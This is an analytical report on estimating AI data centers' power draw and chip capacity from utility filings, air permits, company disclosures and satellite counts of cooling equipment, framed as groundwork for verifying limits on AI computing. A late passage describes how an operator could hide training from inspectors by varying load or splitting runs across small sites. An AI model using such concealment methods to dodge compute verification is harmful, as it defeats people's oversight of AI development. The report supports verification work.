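| Load factor | Blank | Blank |

The maximum demand in the first case was blank in Kunkel's testimony but became public four months later, at the meeting where the commission voted. According to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025), Meta had told regulators it might need 2.2 GW, and Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, told the commissioners the company was planning around that figure.

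Redactions can also be inconsistent within a single document. Burgess's public testimony omits the combined capacity of three proposed battery projects in one passage, but a table two pages later lists them at 200, 200 and 360 MW. It therefore helps to read the whole filing before concluding that a number is secret.

A commission's approval does not mean it has checked the load. Intervenors and staff sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information in the first case, but under Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), the commission approved the plants but not the supply contract. Its staff stated that they did not endorse the contract's terms. Davante Lewis, the commissioner who voted no, said there were "a lot of things I just can't verify", according to News From The States' *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval*.

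### What load an outsider could infer

The ten plants have a combined capacity of 7,540 MW. The campus will probably draw less than that at its peak, because Entergy must keep serving it when a plant breaks down and must hold reserves for the regional grid. It could draw more, though, because it will also be connected to the rest of Entergy's system. In the first case, Meta's minimum payments also cover some power that Entergy buys from others.

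Meta announced a lower figure in July 2026, a planned 5 GW of computing capacity for the campus, according to Baton Rouge Business Report's *Meta prevails as Louisiana regulators block disclosure of data center expansion records*. If that means IT load alone, the whole site would draw about 5.4 GW at Meta's PUE of 1.08.

Opponents' statements allow two rough checks:

- Arbaje (2026), in *Meta hides data center info*, writes that 7,540 MW could meet New Orleans' peak demand six times over, so that peak is about 1,260 MW. In Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Transparency Win*, Arbaje puts the campus at more than four times the city's peak, which is 5.0 GW.
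- Alliance for Affordable Energy's *What Is Meta Hiding?* says the campus would raise Entergy Louisiana's load more than 50 percent above its historic peak. Industrial customers had told regulators that the first 2.2 GW would raise Entergy's needs in the state by roughly 30 percent. If they were comparing peaks, the existing peak is about 7.3 GW and the campus is more than 3.7 GW.

Neither check provides much confirmation, because Arbaje may well have started from Meta's own 5 GW figure and the second check gives only a loose minimum.

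The harder problem is that the ratio of load to plant capacity differs between the two phases. The first phase has 2.2 GW of load for 2,262 MW of plants, a ratio of 97 percent. If the whole campus draws 5.4 GW, the second phase adds 3.2 GW of load for about 5,280 MW of plants, a ratio of only 61 percent. At the first phase's ratio, the second would add 5.1 GW of load and bring the campus to 7.3 GW.

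Entergy may have covered part of the first phase with purchased power and spare capacity, and may have less of both left for the second. Or Meta may have contracted for more power than it has announced. The public filings don't show which, so the estimate for the eventual peak is 5 to 7.3 GW. The lower end seems more likely, because Meta gave its 5 GW figure after Entergy had applied for all seven extra plants.

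Either way, the campus would be very large relative to Meta's existing power use. With a peak of 5.4 GW and an assumed load factor of 85 percent, it would average 4.6 GW, compared with 2.8 GW for the entire company in 2025.

Burgess says the campus's second phase will reach its full contracted demand in September 2031, but the schedule for reaching it is blank. The plants' start dates are a poor substitute for that schedule, because Entergy also plans to serve some of the load during a "bridge period" before all the plants are running.

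Even the sealed load figures are the customer's forecasts. Burgess reports that Entergy took the maximum demand and load factor from Meta and did not analyze what would happen if the load turned out lower. Entergy answered that it had used the best information Meta provided and remained confident in that information. Burgess was testifying for groups that oppose the plants, but neither side disputes that the figures came from Meta.

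### What a minimum charge guarantees

A minimum charge is the same kind of commitment as a take-or-pay tariff. In a simple version, the contract reserves 1,000 MW and bills the customer for at least 80 percent of that. At $15 per kilowatt a month, the customer owes at least:

800,000 kW × $15 = $12 million a month

A customer that draws 300 MW pays the same capacity charge as one that draws 800 MW, because the customer must meet a minimum payment but not a minimum load. Amazon's minimum commitments to Talen work the same way.

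Entergy bases Meta's minimum charges on the cost of the plants. In the second case, the charges are supposed to recover capital costs, profit, taxes, insurance and fixed upkeep over 20 years, but not fuel. The amount is blank, but the plants' estimated cost, $12.9 billion, is public. If the annual charge were a tenth of that, Meta would owe about $1.3 billion a year even if its data-center buildings were empty.

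The minimum payment is a lot for unused power, but Meta plans to spend more than $50 billion on the campus. If it later had no use for the chips, or couldn't get them, paying the minimum could be much cheaper than filling the buildings with them.

Knowing what Meta actually paid would help in estimating its load only in some cases. Burgess found that Meta's ordinary charges would exceed the minimum at its projected load. A small drop in load would therefore lower the bill, but after a larger drop Meta would pay the minimum, which it would owe at any load from zero up to the threshold where ordinary charges exceed it. Fuel payments would follow actual use much more closely, but Entergy recovers fuel costs through a charge spread over all its customers.

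As at Susquehanna, the plants' output does not reveal the campus's load. The first settlement treats the plants as resources for all of Entergy's customers and has Entergy offer their power to the regional market, so they could run at full power while the campus was idle. The plants may also outlast Meta's contract. Pelican Institute's *Entergy's New Mega-Deal* points out that three of the seven new plants are financed over about three decades, while the contract lasts two decades.

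### What hides a customer

Entergy filed its first application for "Service to a Single Customer for a Project in North Louisiana" in October 2024. Meta's campus became public that December. Until then, anyone following the docket could learn that a customer wanted 2,262 MW of new gas plants, but the title did not identify the customer.

Companies often sign utility contracts through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. Laidley LLC and Evest LLC both belong to Meta, but searching a list of utility customers for "Meta" would find neither. One way to identify the parent is to look for a guarantee. A new subsidiary may have few assets, so the utility wants a richer company to promise payment. Entergy's settlement refers to such guarantees from the parent.

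A data center's majority owner may not be the company that uses its power. Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a joint venture called Beignet Investor LLC that took an 80 percent stake in the data center and left Meta with 20 percent. An estimator who looked only at ownership might attribute most of the site's load to an investment fund.

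Non-disclosure agreements keep people who know the numbers from publishing them. Intervenors in Louisiana can read sealed exhibits if they sign a confidentiality agreement, though a stricter category limits some material to attorneys' eyes only. Burgess and Kunkel therefore know figures they had to leave out of their public testimony. That testimony can still be informative. For example, Burgess calls the redacted load factor "very high for any load", which suggests that Meta expects the data center to run close to its peak most of the time.

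In the second case, opponents asked for a subpoena in June 2026, and on 10 July a judge at the Louisiana Public Service Commission ordered Meta to hand over evidence supporting the amount of electricity it said the campus would need. Meta argued that the records contained trade secrets. The commissioners reversed the order on 12 August by 3 votes to 1, according to the commission's transcript (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2026). Meta was not formally a party to the case, and its lawyer declined to answer a commissioner's questions before the vote.

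Even if the order had stood, the opponents might have received the documents under seal. A similar request had failed in the first case, partly because it came too close to the hearing, according to Lewis.

The first settlement requires Entergy to report the customer's usage, demand and billing to the commission's staff every year. These reports will be a much better record than any of the sources above, but the same clause makes them confidential and bars the staff from sharing them with anyone else. The public will get less useful documents, such as annual reports on power quality, which Entergy can stop filing after three trouble-free years of full operation.

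### Power made on site

A company that generates its own power may not need a utility contract, a PPA or a commission's approval. Developers increasingly consider on-site generation because of long waits for a grid connection, which Orrick says now approach a decade in some places. A nuclear plant that supplies power behind the meter is at least already known, but gas turbines can arrive on trucks and start running within months.

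Because it burns fuel, a large on-site gas plant in the US normally needs an air permit from a state or local agency. The application usually lists the number of turbines or engines, their size and their maximum emissions. The site also needs a gas pipeline, which has separate records.

xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows both how useful air permits are and how they can fail. In January 2025 an xAI affiliate called CTC Property applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs that the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, released that April showed 35, with a combined capacity of about 421 MW. The city's mayor said that only 15 were running. Thermal images taken later that month showed 33 giving off heat.

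The local health department held that temporary turbines did not need a permit for their first 364 days, which the law center disputed. A site could therefore have turbines without a permit. In July 2025 the department approved the 15 turbines in the application, with a total capacity of 247 MW. By then xAI had begun removing others.

To turn a permit into an upper bound on load, an estimator can use:

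maximum load = (turbines − spares) × output per turbine + grid supply

The 15 permitted turbines average 16.5 MW each. If xAI keeps two as spares, the other 13 can supply about 214 MW. The site also had a 150 MW grid connection by then, so the data center could draw at most 364 MW, or 397 MW if all 15 turbines run. The true limit is somewhat lower, because the plant uses a little power itself and gas turbines lose output in the heat of a Memphis summer.

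The number of spare units is a guess unless the application gives it, and a site with no grid connection needs more spares. Emissions calculations sometimes help, since an operator that doesn't intend to run every unit all year may ask for a limit on total fuel or hours. Small turbines use roughly 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per MWh. If a permit capped annual fuel at 15 trillion Btu, the plant could generate 1.5 million MWh a year, an average of 171 MW, regardless of how many turbines it had.

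These calculations assume that the operator installs only what the permit allows. The photographs, however, showed 35 turbines, 33 of them hot. If those 33 were of average size, they could have produced 397 MW without any grid power. This is again an upper bound, because heat shows that a turbine is running but not how much power it is producing. An analyst relying on the application would have put the turbines' maximum at 247 MW, more than a third too low.

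### Meta's and Microsoft's gas projects

In a letter published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), three senators asked Meta about gas power for its data centers in Ohio and El Paso, Texas. They gave the sizes as 400 MW for the Ohio project, called Socrates, and up to 1 GW for El Paso. These figures may not be comparable, because the 400 MW is generating capacity, whereas 1 GW is the size Meta announced for the whole El Paso campus in 2025. Counting the 1 GW as gas generation could overstate the turbine capacity there by a wide margin.

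The Ohio plants are in New Albany, where Meta's existing data center drew an average of only 60 MW in 2024. They belong to the pipeline company Williams, which applied for state approval through a subsidiary called Will-Power OH, so searching permits for Meta's name would miss them. The plants don't limit the load of Meta's new campus in New Albany, because the campus can also draw power from the grid.

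The senators asked Meta what kind of generators it would use because they were concerned about pollution, but the answer also matters for estimating load. A 400 MW plant with 20 units of 20 MW each could supply 360 MW with two units in reserve, while one with four units of 100 MW each could supply only 300 MW with one in reserve.

Microsoft's largest known gas deal has even less public detail. Day (2026), in *Microsoft’s emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom*, reports that the company signed with Chevron in June 2026 to power a new data center complex from an "enormous" plant planned for West Texas, but does not give the plant's capacity. Chevron had told investors in November 2025 that its first power project for a data center would be in West Texas, with 2,500 MW at first and possibly 5,000 MW later.

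If this is the same plant, and a fifth of the initial capacity is in reserve, it could support a load of up to 2,000 MW. That would be nearly half the average draw of all Microsoft's facilities in fiscal year 2025. Texas does not require a company like Chevron to prove to the state's utility commission that a plant is needed, so there may never be testimony like Burgess's about it. The air permit would be the first document to look for.

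Because Chevron would own the plant, Microsoft should report the power as purchased electricity. If deliveries began in late 2027, they would fall in Microsoft's fiscal year 2028, and the company would publish that year's data in mid-2029 on its current schedule.

Air permits are useful for estimating load even at data centers that get all their power from the grid, because their backup diesel generators usually need permits too. Operators traditionally install enough generators to power the whole site during an outage, so the generators' combined capacity, minus spares, is an upper bound on the load. This bound is less reliable for AI training sites, where a company may accept an interruption and buy backup for only part of its equipment.

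## From megawatts to chips and computing capacity

An agreement that limits AI computing would probably set its limits in chips or operations, so an estimator has to convert a load in megawatts into one of those. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centers, publishes most of the formulas and chip data for this. Starting from a company's average load, the calculation has six steps:

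1. IT load = average load ÷ PUE. This follows from the definition of PUE.
2. AI load = IT load × AI share. The AI share is the part of the IT load that AI servers use, and the large companies do not publish it.
3. Rated capacity = AI load ÷ average draw. Servers seldom all run at full power, and Epoch AI puts the average draw of AI data centers at 60 to 80 percent of capacity.
4. Number of chips = rated capacity ÷ IT power per chip. Epoch calculates IT power per chip as the chip's own rated power × server overhead × IT overhead.
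5. Computing capacity = number of chips × operations per second per chip, a figure that chip makers list in their data sheets.
6. Operations performed = computing capacity × utilization × time. Utilization is the share of its maximum operations that a chip actually performs.

If the starting figure is a site's maximum power, such as the size of its grid connection, the estimator leaves out the average draw and uses a higher PUE, because cooling equipment uses the most power on hot days. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

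### Power and performance per chip

An AI chip uses less than half of the power that a data center needs to run it. For Nvidia's GB200 system, Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 times as much as its AI chips, because it also contains ordinary processors and networking. Switches and other equipment outside the servers add 14 percent, and a peak PUE of 1.4 covers cooling and electrical losses:

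1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44

A chip rated at 1,200 W needs about 2.9 kW from the site, or about 2.4 times its rating. This multiplier depends on the building. Epoch AI rounds it to 2.5 for an estimate of all the AI chips in the world, but at Google's annual PUE of 1.09 it is 1.9. Using 2.5 to estimate Google's chips from its site power would undercount them by about a quarter.

A common rule of thumb is that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 130 MW. An H100 is rated at 700 W, and the multiplier in an older formula from Epoch AI gives nearly the same answer:

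700 W × 1.82 × 100,000 ≈ 127 MW

That works out to 1,275 W per chip, which Epoch now uses for the server alone. Adding 14 percent for equipment outside the servers gives 145 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site would need about 203 MW, so it matters a lot whether a quoted "130 MW" refers to the servers or the whole site.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses H100-equivalents to compare chips of different makes. One H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a chip twice as fast by this measure counts as two H100-equivalents. The figures below come from that page and from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), or follow from them by division.

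| Chip | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, H200 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,216 W | 2.53 | 1,140 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 |
| Google TPUs, v5 and later (average) | – | – | 1,009 |
| Google TPUv7 (Ironwood) | under 2,280 W | 2.3 | over 1,009 |

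The Nvidia rows are the most reliable, because Nvidia publishes power figures for its servers. Amazon has not published specifications for its Trainium2 servers, and Epoch uses the overhead of an Nvidia system for Google's chips. The upper limit of 2,280 W for Ironwood is what the chip would draw if it were no more efficient than Google's average TPU. Google rates Ironwood at twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, so the true figure should be lower.

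Ambiguous chip names can make a chip count off by a factor of two. A GB200 "superchip" contains two AI chips, but according to Epoch, companies that announce 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 single chips. The table counts single chips.

H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic performance. Epoch AI points out that chips also differ in memory and software, so the conversion works better for training than for other uses.

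The same numbers can be used to test a site estimate in reverse, by converting chips to megawatts. Epoch counts 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 of the GB200's at xAI's first Memphis data center. At full rated power, these chips would need about 353 MW of IT power, or 495 MW with a peak PUE of 1.4. The turbines permitted in July 2025 and the grid connection could supply at most 397 MW. So either the site had power that was missing from those two records, as the aerial photographs had already shown once, or the chips and cooling never drew their full rated power at the same time.

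### How much of Google's load is AI

Google's data centers run search, video, maps, email and storage as well as AI, and Google does not publish how much of their electricity goes to AI. Its closest disclosure is a statement in its *2025 Environmental Report* (2025) that its growing electricity needs "aren't solely driven by AI", which names Cloud, Search and YouTube as other causes. This is weak evidence that AI isn't the only cause, because Google Cloud rents out AI chips and Search now includes AI answers, so growth in either can come from AI.

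Google's published energy use per prompt is little help in estimating AI's share of its data-center load. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), all at Google, measured the energy used to serve AI models, including idle machines and data-center overhead as well as the chips. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in Google's Gemini apps in May 2025. Ten billion such prompts a day would average 100 MW, about 2 percent of Google's data-center load in 2025. But AI's total share could be many times larger, because the median doesn't reflect the energy used by unusually long prompts and the figure excludes training, video and cloud customers.

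Load growth gives a better range. Google's data-center electricity use rose 17 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2025. Working back from the 2025 total of 42.4 TWh gives about 20.6 TWh for 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

- For a high value, suppose that everything Google added after 2022 was for AI. That is 21.8 TWh, or 51 percent of the 2025 total. Google already ran some AI in 2022, so 55 percent is a reasonable figure.
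- For a low value, suppose that only half of the 11.8 TWh added in 2025 was for AI and that AI used almost nothing before. That gives 14 percent, or roughly 15.

Neither is a strict limit. If Google's other services needed less electricity as it replaced old servers, AI's use could have grown by more than the total did. The middle value of 35 percent in the next table is just the midpoint between the two.

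### Google's 2025 load through the whole chain

Google's data centers averaged 4,842 MW in 2025, according to the accountants' figures. The IT load was about 4,480 MW, assuming a PUE of 1.09 and allowing for the colocation overhead that Google excludes from its total.

The middle value for efficiency is 1,000 H100-equivalents per MW, close to the average for Google's TPUs. The low and high values follow Epoch's range for a mixed fleet of TPUs and Nvidia chips. The utilization figures are assumptions. Large training runs might reach 40 percent of a chip's peak, while answering users' requests usually achieves much less.

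| Step | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT load | 4,480 MW | 4,480 MW | 4,480 MW | 1.0 |
| AI share | 15% | 35% | 55% | 3.7 |
| AI load | 670 MW | 1,570 MW | 2,460 MW | 3.7 |
| Average draw, as a share of rated power | 80% | 70% | 60% | 1.3 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 800 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1.6 |
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 0.67 million | 2.2 million | 5.1 million | 7.6 |
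| Utilization | 15% | 25% | 40% | 2.7 |
| Operations in the year | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 20 |

The AI share adds the most uncertainty. If it were known exactly, the high estimate of computing capacity would be about twice the low one, instead of 7.6 times. The range for operations is probably too wide, because the high case assumes chips draw little power yet perform many operations.

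The method works much better for OpenAI, since nearly all of its computing is AI. The company disclosed that it used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, so the high end is only 1.75 times the low end. Some of the remaining uncertainty arises because OpenAI did not make clear whether it meant IT power or the power of whole sites, though Epoch gives IT power a 90 percent chance. The choice of chips matters less. In Epoch's estimate for Anthropic, raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20 to 80 percent lowers computing capacity by only 15 percent.

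Epoch estimated Google's computing capacity from chip sales rather than electricity. It estimates that Google had 0.96 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2024 and 3.42 million a year later. If the fleet grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 1.9 million in 2025, not far below the middle case of 2.2 million. With a range this wide, the agreement could easily be luck, and both estimates rely on Epoch's chip data. Still, the agreement makes the ends of the range look unlikely.

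An estimator could also work backwards from Epoch's chip count to the share of Google's electricity used for AI, which comes to about 30 percent. But using that share to estimate Google's chips would only return Epoch's count.

An estimate based on Google's average electricity use in 2025 also understates the computing capacity it had at the end of the year, for two reasons. First, Google's total load at the end of December was perhaps 18 percent above the year's average, but its running AI capacity was nearly 80 percent above average on Epoch's figures. Scaling the estimate up in line with total load would therefore still leave it too low. Second, the estimate omits chips that Google had bought but not yet switched on, because they used no electricity. Epoch estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents, about 1.6 million more than were running.

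### Why electricity understates the growth of computing

Google's data centers used 38 percent more electricity in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the company's running AI capacity grew about 3.6-fold. Capacity would have doubled even if the 2024 figure were at the top of Epoch's range and the 2025 figure at the bottom. Epoch estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown at a similar rate, 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of over 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

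Part of the difference is that AI started as a small share of Google's load. In the middle case, AI servers averaged 1.57 GW in 2025. Google's total IT load grew by about 1.25 GW that year. If three-quarters of that growth was AI, then AI servers averaged 0.63 GW in 2024, and their load grew 2.5-fold while the total grew by 38 percent.

Better chips account for most of the rest. Replacing H100s with GB200s raises computing capacity by 76 percent at the same IT power. Google reports that its Trillium chip is 67 percent more energy efficient than the TPU v5e and that Ironwood has twice Trillium's performance per watt, which makes Ironwood 3.3 times as efficient as the v5e. Vahdat and colleagues report that Google's servers as a whole did over six times as much computing per unit of electricity in 2024 as five years before, a gain of about 43 percent a year. If AI servers improved at that pace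 too, a 2.5-fold rise in their load would mean a 3.5-fold rise in computing, close to Epoch's 3.6.

This means that a flat electricity bill is poor evidence that a company has stopped expanding its computing. It could keep the same buildings and the same grid connection, replace the servers every few years and multiply its capacity. The improvement is not automatic, though. The GB300 draws more power than the GB200 and performs the same number of 8-bit operations, so on this measure it is slightly less efficient. (Its advantages lie elsewhere, including in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100-equivalent ignores.)

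Chip makers' efficiency claims can also distort estimates of computing capacity. Google's report repeats Nvidia's estimate that its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, is 25 times as energy efficient as the H100. The gain calculated from peak operations is less than a factor of 2. Nvidia's number may be right for a particular task, but using it to convert megawatts to computing capacity would overstate a company's capacity about fourteenfold.

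Software improvements make electricity use an even less reliable guide to how much useful work a data center does. The energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, from 7.91 to 0.24 watt-hours. Chips cannot have improved nearly that much in a year, so most of the gain must have come from smaller or better-designed models and from keeping the chips busier. Counting operations would also miss much of this gain.

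### What the load does not reveal about use

A limit on AI development might apply only to training, or only to training runs above a certain size, but an electricity bill doesn't separate the power used to train a model from the power used to answer users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's split in 2025 at roughly half for research and training and half for serving users, with a higher research share in 2024. Nobody could have inferred that change from the 1.9 GW figure.

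AI servers tend to draw more of their rated power when training models than when answering users. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that training servers run at 80 percent utilization, that servers answering users will run at 20 percent in 2030, and that an idle AI server draws 20 percent of its rated power. If power rises linearly with utilization, training servers average 84 percent of their rated power and servers answering users average 36 percent.

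This doesn't help someone who has only an annual total. An average draw of 60 percent could come from an even mixture of the two, or from training servers that were idle for part of the year. The estimator also can't calculate the average draw without already knowing the number of chips. The difference also makes the chip count more uncertain. If Google's AI servers averaged 36 percent of rated power instead of 70, the middle case would rise from 2.2 million to 4.4 million H100-equivalents.

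Power readings taken every minute would show more, since training tends to keep chips busy for weeks while user demand rises and falls through the day. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it is likely to be difficult to tell what a chip is doing from its power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to hide it. They expect better results if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then match known activities to their power readings. If inspectors lack that access, an operator could disguise training by varying the load, for instance by pausing the run every night.

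A developer's total electricity use also doesn't show whether it is doing one large training run or many small ones. Epoch estimates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The developer could instead use all those chips for one much larger run and consume the same amount of electricity.

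Looking at single sites does not solve this problem either. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers work as one, so that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could contribute to a large training run. Five thousand H100s need only about 7 MW of IT power, and a company like Meta would not normally list a leased site that small separately.

How Google divides its AI chips among different uses is also unclear. Its finance chief has said that about half of its AI computing in 2025 served the cloud business, though Epoch AI could not tell whether the split refers to power, money or computing capacity. Epoch's best guess is that 46 percent (range 32 to 67 percent) of Google's running AI capacity at the end of 2025 served Google DeepMind, which develops Google's leading models, including the capacity used to answer users with those models. The rest went to outside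 customers and to uses such as choosing advertisements, so even a correct estimate of the share used for AI would greatly overstate the computing that Google used to develop its own models.

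## How analysts' estimates have compared with one another

Several organizations have estimated the capacity or electricity use of data centers, some from energy records and others from chip sales, server shipments or satellite images. Agreement between two estimates is good evidence only if the analysts worked from different records, because two analysts who start from the same sustainability report will both repeat its mistakes.

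### What each estimate starts from

The market-research firm Structure Research works mainly from energy records. Its *2026 State of Environmental Impact* (2026) draws on the sustainability reports of 38 data-center providers, most of which lease space to others, and 9 hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Oracle and three Chinese companies). It puts the hyperscalers' 2025 electricity use at 154.5 TWh and their self-built IT capacity at 21.6 GW. Much of this is estimated. The latest company reports covered 2024, so the firm projected 2025 from earlier trends. It also used benchmarks from other companies to fill in data-center figures for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three others.

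Other analysts start from individual sites. 451 Research's total for Amazon comes from a database of data centers that S&P Global sells to subscribers. For *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), Guidi, Dominici and colleagues bought a list of sites from the directory Baxtel and checked the buildings against satellite images. For 403 sites, they multiplied the electrical capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed average load of 48 to 70 percent. This gives 68 to 99 TWh for May 2024 to April 2025, with a central estimate of 82 TWh at 58 percent load.

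Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database combines satellite images with permits and company statements. On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory, bases its estimate on the number of installed servers. According to Guidi and colleagues, it takes that number from the market-research firm IDC, estimates how hard the servers run, and adds overhead using a power usage effectiveness (PUE) ratio. LBNL found that companies' in-house data centers accounted for nearly 10 percent of US server electricity in 2023, down from more than 60 percent in 2014.

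Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating who owns AI chips relies on Nvidia's comments about its earnings, analysts' estimates and the large companies' capital spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about a quarter. The chips that Epoch had counted by January 2026 would need more than 10 GW of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

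These methods overlap. Epoch AI often uses its own ownership estimates to infer which chips a data center contains, and it calculates the 46 percent coverage by comparing the database with its count of chip sales. The two sets of computing figures therefore can't fully check each other. The power figures are a better check because Epoch often estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual AI developers combine power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' figures and data-center research, so they do not independently confirm any of those sources.

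### Amazon in 2025, by four methods

Amazon is a good company for comparing methods because it does not publish its electricity use, so analysts have had to estimate it indirectly. The table converts four figures, as far as possible, to average IT load in 2025. The emissions and water rows use the estimates inferred earlier from Amazon's own disclosures.

| Evidence | Starting figure | What it covers | Average IT load in 2025 |
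|---|---|---|---|
| Count of data centers | Over 7.2 GW, early 2026 | Installed IT capacity at self-built sites | 4.4 GW, or 5.5 GW with colocation |
| Location-based emissions | 21.82 million tonnes | All the electricity Amazon buys | 5.2–6.8 GW |
| Water withdrawal | 9.39 billion liters | Owned, leased and shared data centers | 8.9 GW |
| Chip sales | About 2.5 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | AI chips only | 1.4–2.5 GW at year-end |

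The estimate in the first row needs the most conversion. If the servers draw 70 percent of installed capacity, 7.2 GW of capacity corresponds to a load of 5.0 GW. Amazon's load was growing by about 22 percent a year, so the average for 2025 was about 4.4 GW. Colocation sites supply about a fifth of Amazon's computing, and adding them gives 5.5 GW. If the servers draw between 60 and 80 percent of capacity, the range is 4.7 to 6.3 GW. The figure could be higher if 451 Research's count also leaves out buildings that Amazon leases whole.

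After conversion to a common basis, the estimates from site counts and emissions overlap, even though they rely on largely different data. Their agreement is further evidence that the estimate of 8.9 GW from water use is too high. The estimate from chips covers only part of the load, so it is mainly useful as a minimum.

Estimates that measure different quantities can seem to agree if they aren't converted to a common measure. The site count gives 7.2 GW of installed IT capacity at sites Amazon built. That figure falls within the range of 6.0 to 7.7 GW implied by Amazon's emissions, but the range is for average load at all of Amazon's data centers, including cooling.

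### Testing the totals against company reports

Structure Research published its 2025 estimate in April 2026, before Google, Microsoft or Meta had released their latest figures. Given those figures, the estimate appears too low. The three companies used about 104 TWh in their latest reporting years. With the 52 to 68 TWh inferred for Amazon, the four companies' total is 156 to 172 TWh, more than Structure Research estimated for nine companies.

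Structure Research's error came partly from projecting a trend. It expected hyperscalers' electricity use to grow 23 percent in 2025, but use rose 39 percent at Google's data centers and 35 percent at Meta. Its 2024 starting point of 125.6 TWh was probably too low as well. Google, Meta and Microsoft together used about 82 TWh that year, with Microsoft's use estimated as the average of two fiscal years. That leaves 43 TWh for Amazon and five other companies, but Amazon alone probably used 43 to 56 TWh.

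The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, gives a higher estimate. Guidi and colleagues cite its figure of about 200 TWh for all US data centers in 2024, with hyperscalers using about 60 percent, or 120 TWh. That is nearly as much as Structure Research's total for hyperscalers in the whole world. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because they leave less than 6 TWh for use outside the US, and Microsoft alone used 13 TWh outside North America in fiscal year 2024. The IEA may count more companies as hyperscalers, but the company reports also fit its figure better:

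- Google used about 23 TWh in North America in 2024, if its regional split was the same as in 2025.
- Microsoft used about 19 TWh there.
- Meta used at most 18 TWh.
- Amazon probably used 37 to 48 TWh in the US, if its load is spread like its self-built capacity.

These add up to between 97 and 108 TWh, which leaves 12 to 23 TWh for everyone else. So 120 TWh is plausible, though perhaps a little high.

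The academic total of 82 TWh is lower because Guidi and colleagues could measure the buildings at only 403 of their 675 sites. If the other 272 sites were the same size on average, the central estimate would rise to 137 TWh and the low estimate to 113 TWh. Either those sites are smaller, or US hyperscale data centers draw less than 58 percent of their capacity on average.

Dividing one of Structure Research's totals by another can be misleading. In its data, colocation providers have 49.6 GW of IT capacity and use 166.2 TWh of electricity a year. With their PUE of 1.38, this would mean their servers average only 28 percent of capacity. The same calculation gives 67 percent for hyperscalers. The results probably differ because the data count electricity used at leased sites under hyperscalers but the buildings' capacity under colocation.

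### How accurate the satellite method is

Epoch AI's satellite method works because a data center's cooling equipment has to be large enough for the heat its computers give off. Analysts count the cooling units on the roof or beside the building and measure their fans. They then use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat the units can remove:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

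The overhead term accounts for the additional heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model put their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists 144,480 gallons of water per minute for the same towers, which converts to 212 MW.

Epoch AI reports that where it had another figure to compare with, such as a chip count, its model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch tuned the model using the same reference data. Epoch also estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a site's estimate is 100 MW, the true value would then usually be between 71 and 140 MW, but one site in five would be outside that range.

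Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and its cooling model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW. Epoch rejected the figure as unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were condensers. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, each of which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

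Using more kinds of evidence reduces the risk of error. For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. These included company statements and results from Epoch's cooling and chip models. Epoch settled on 147 MW.

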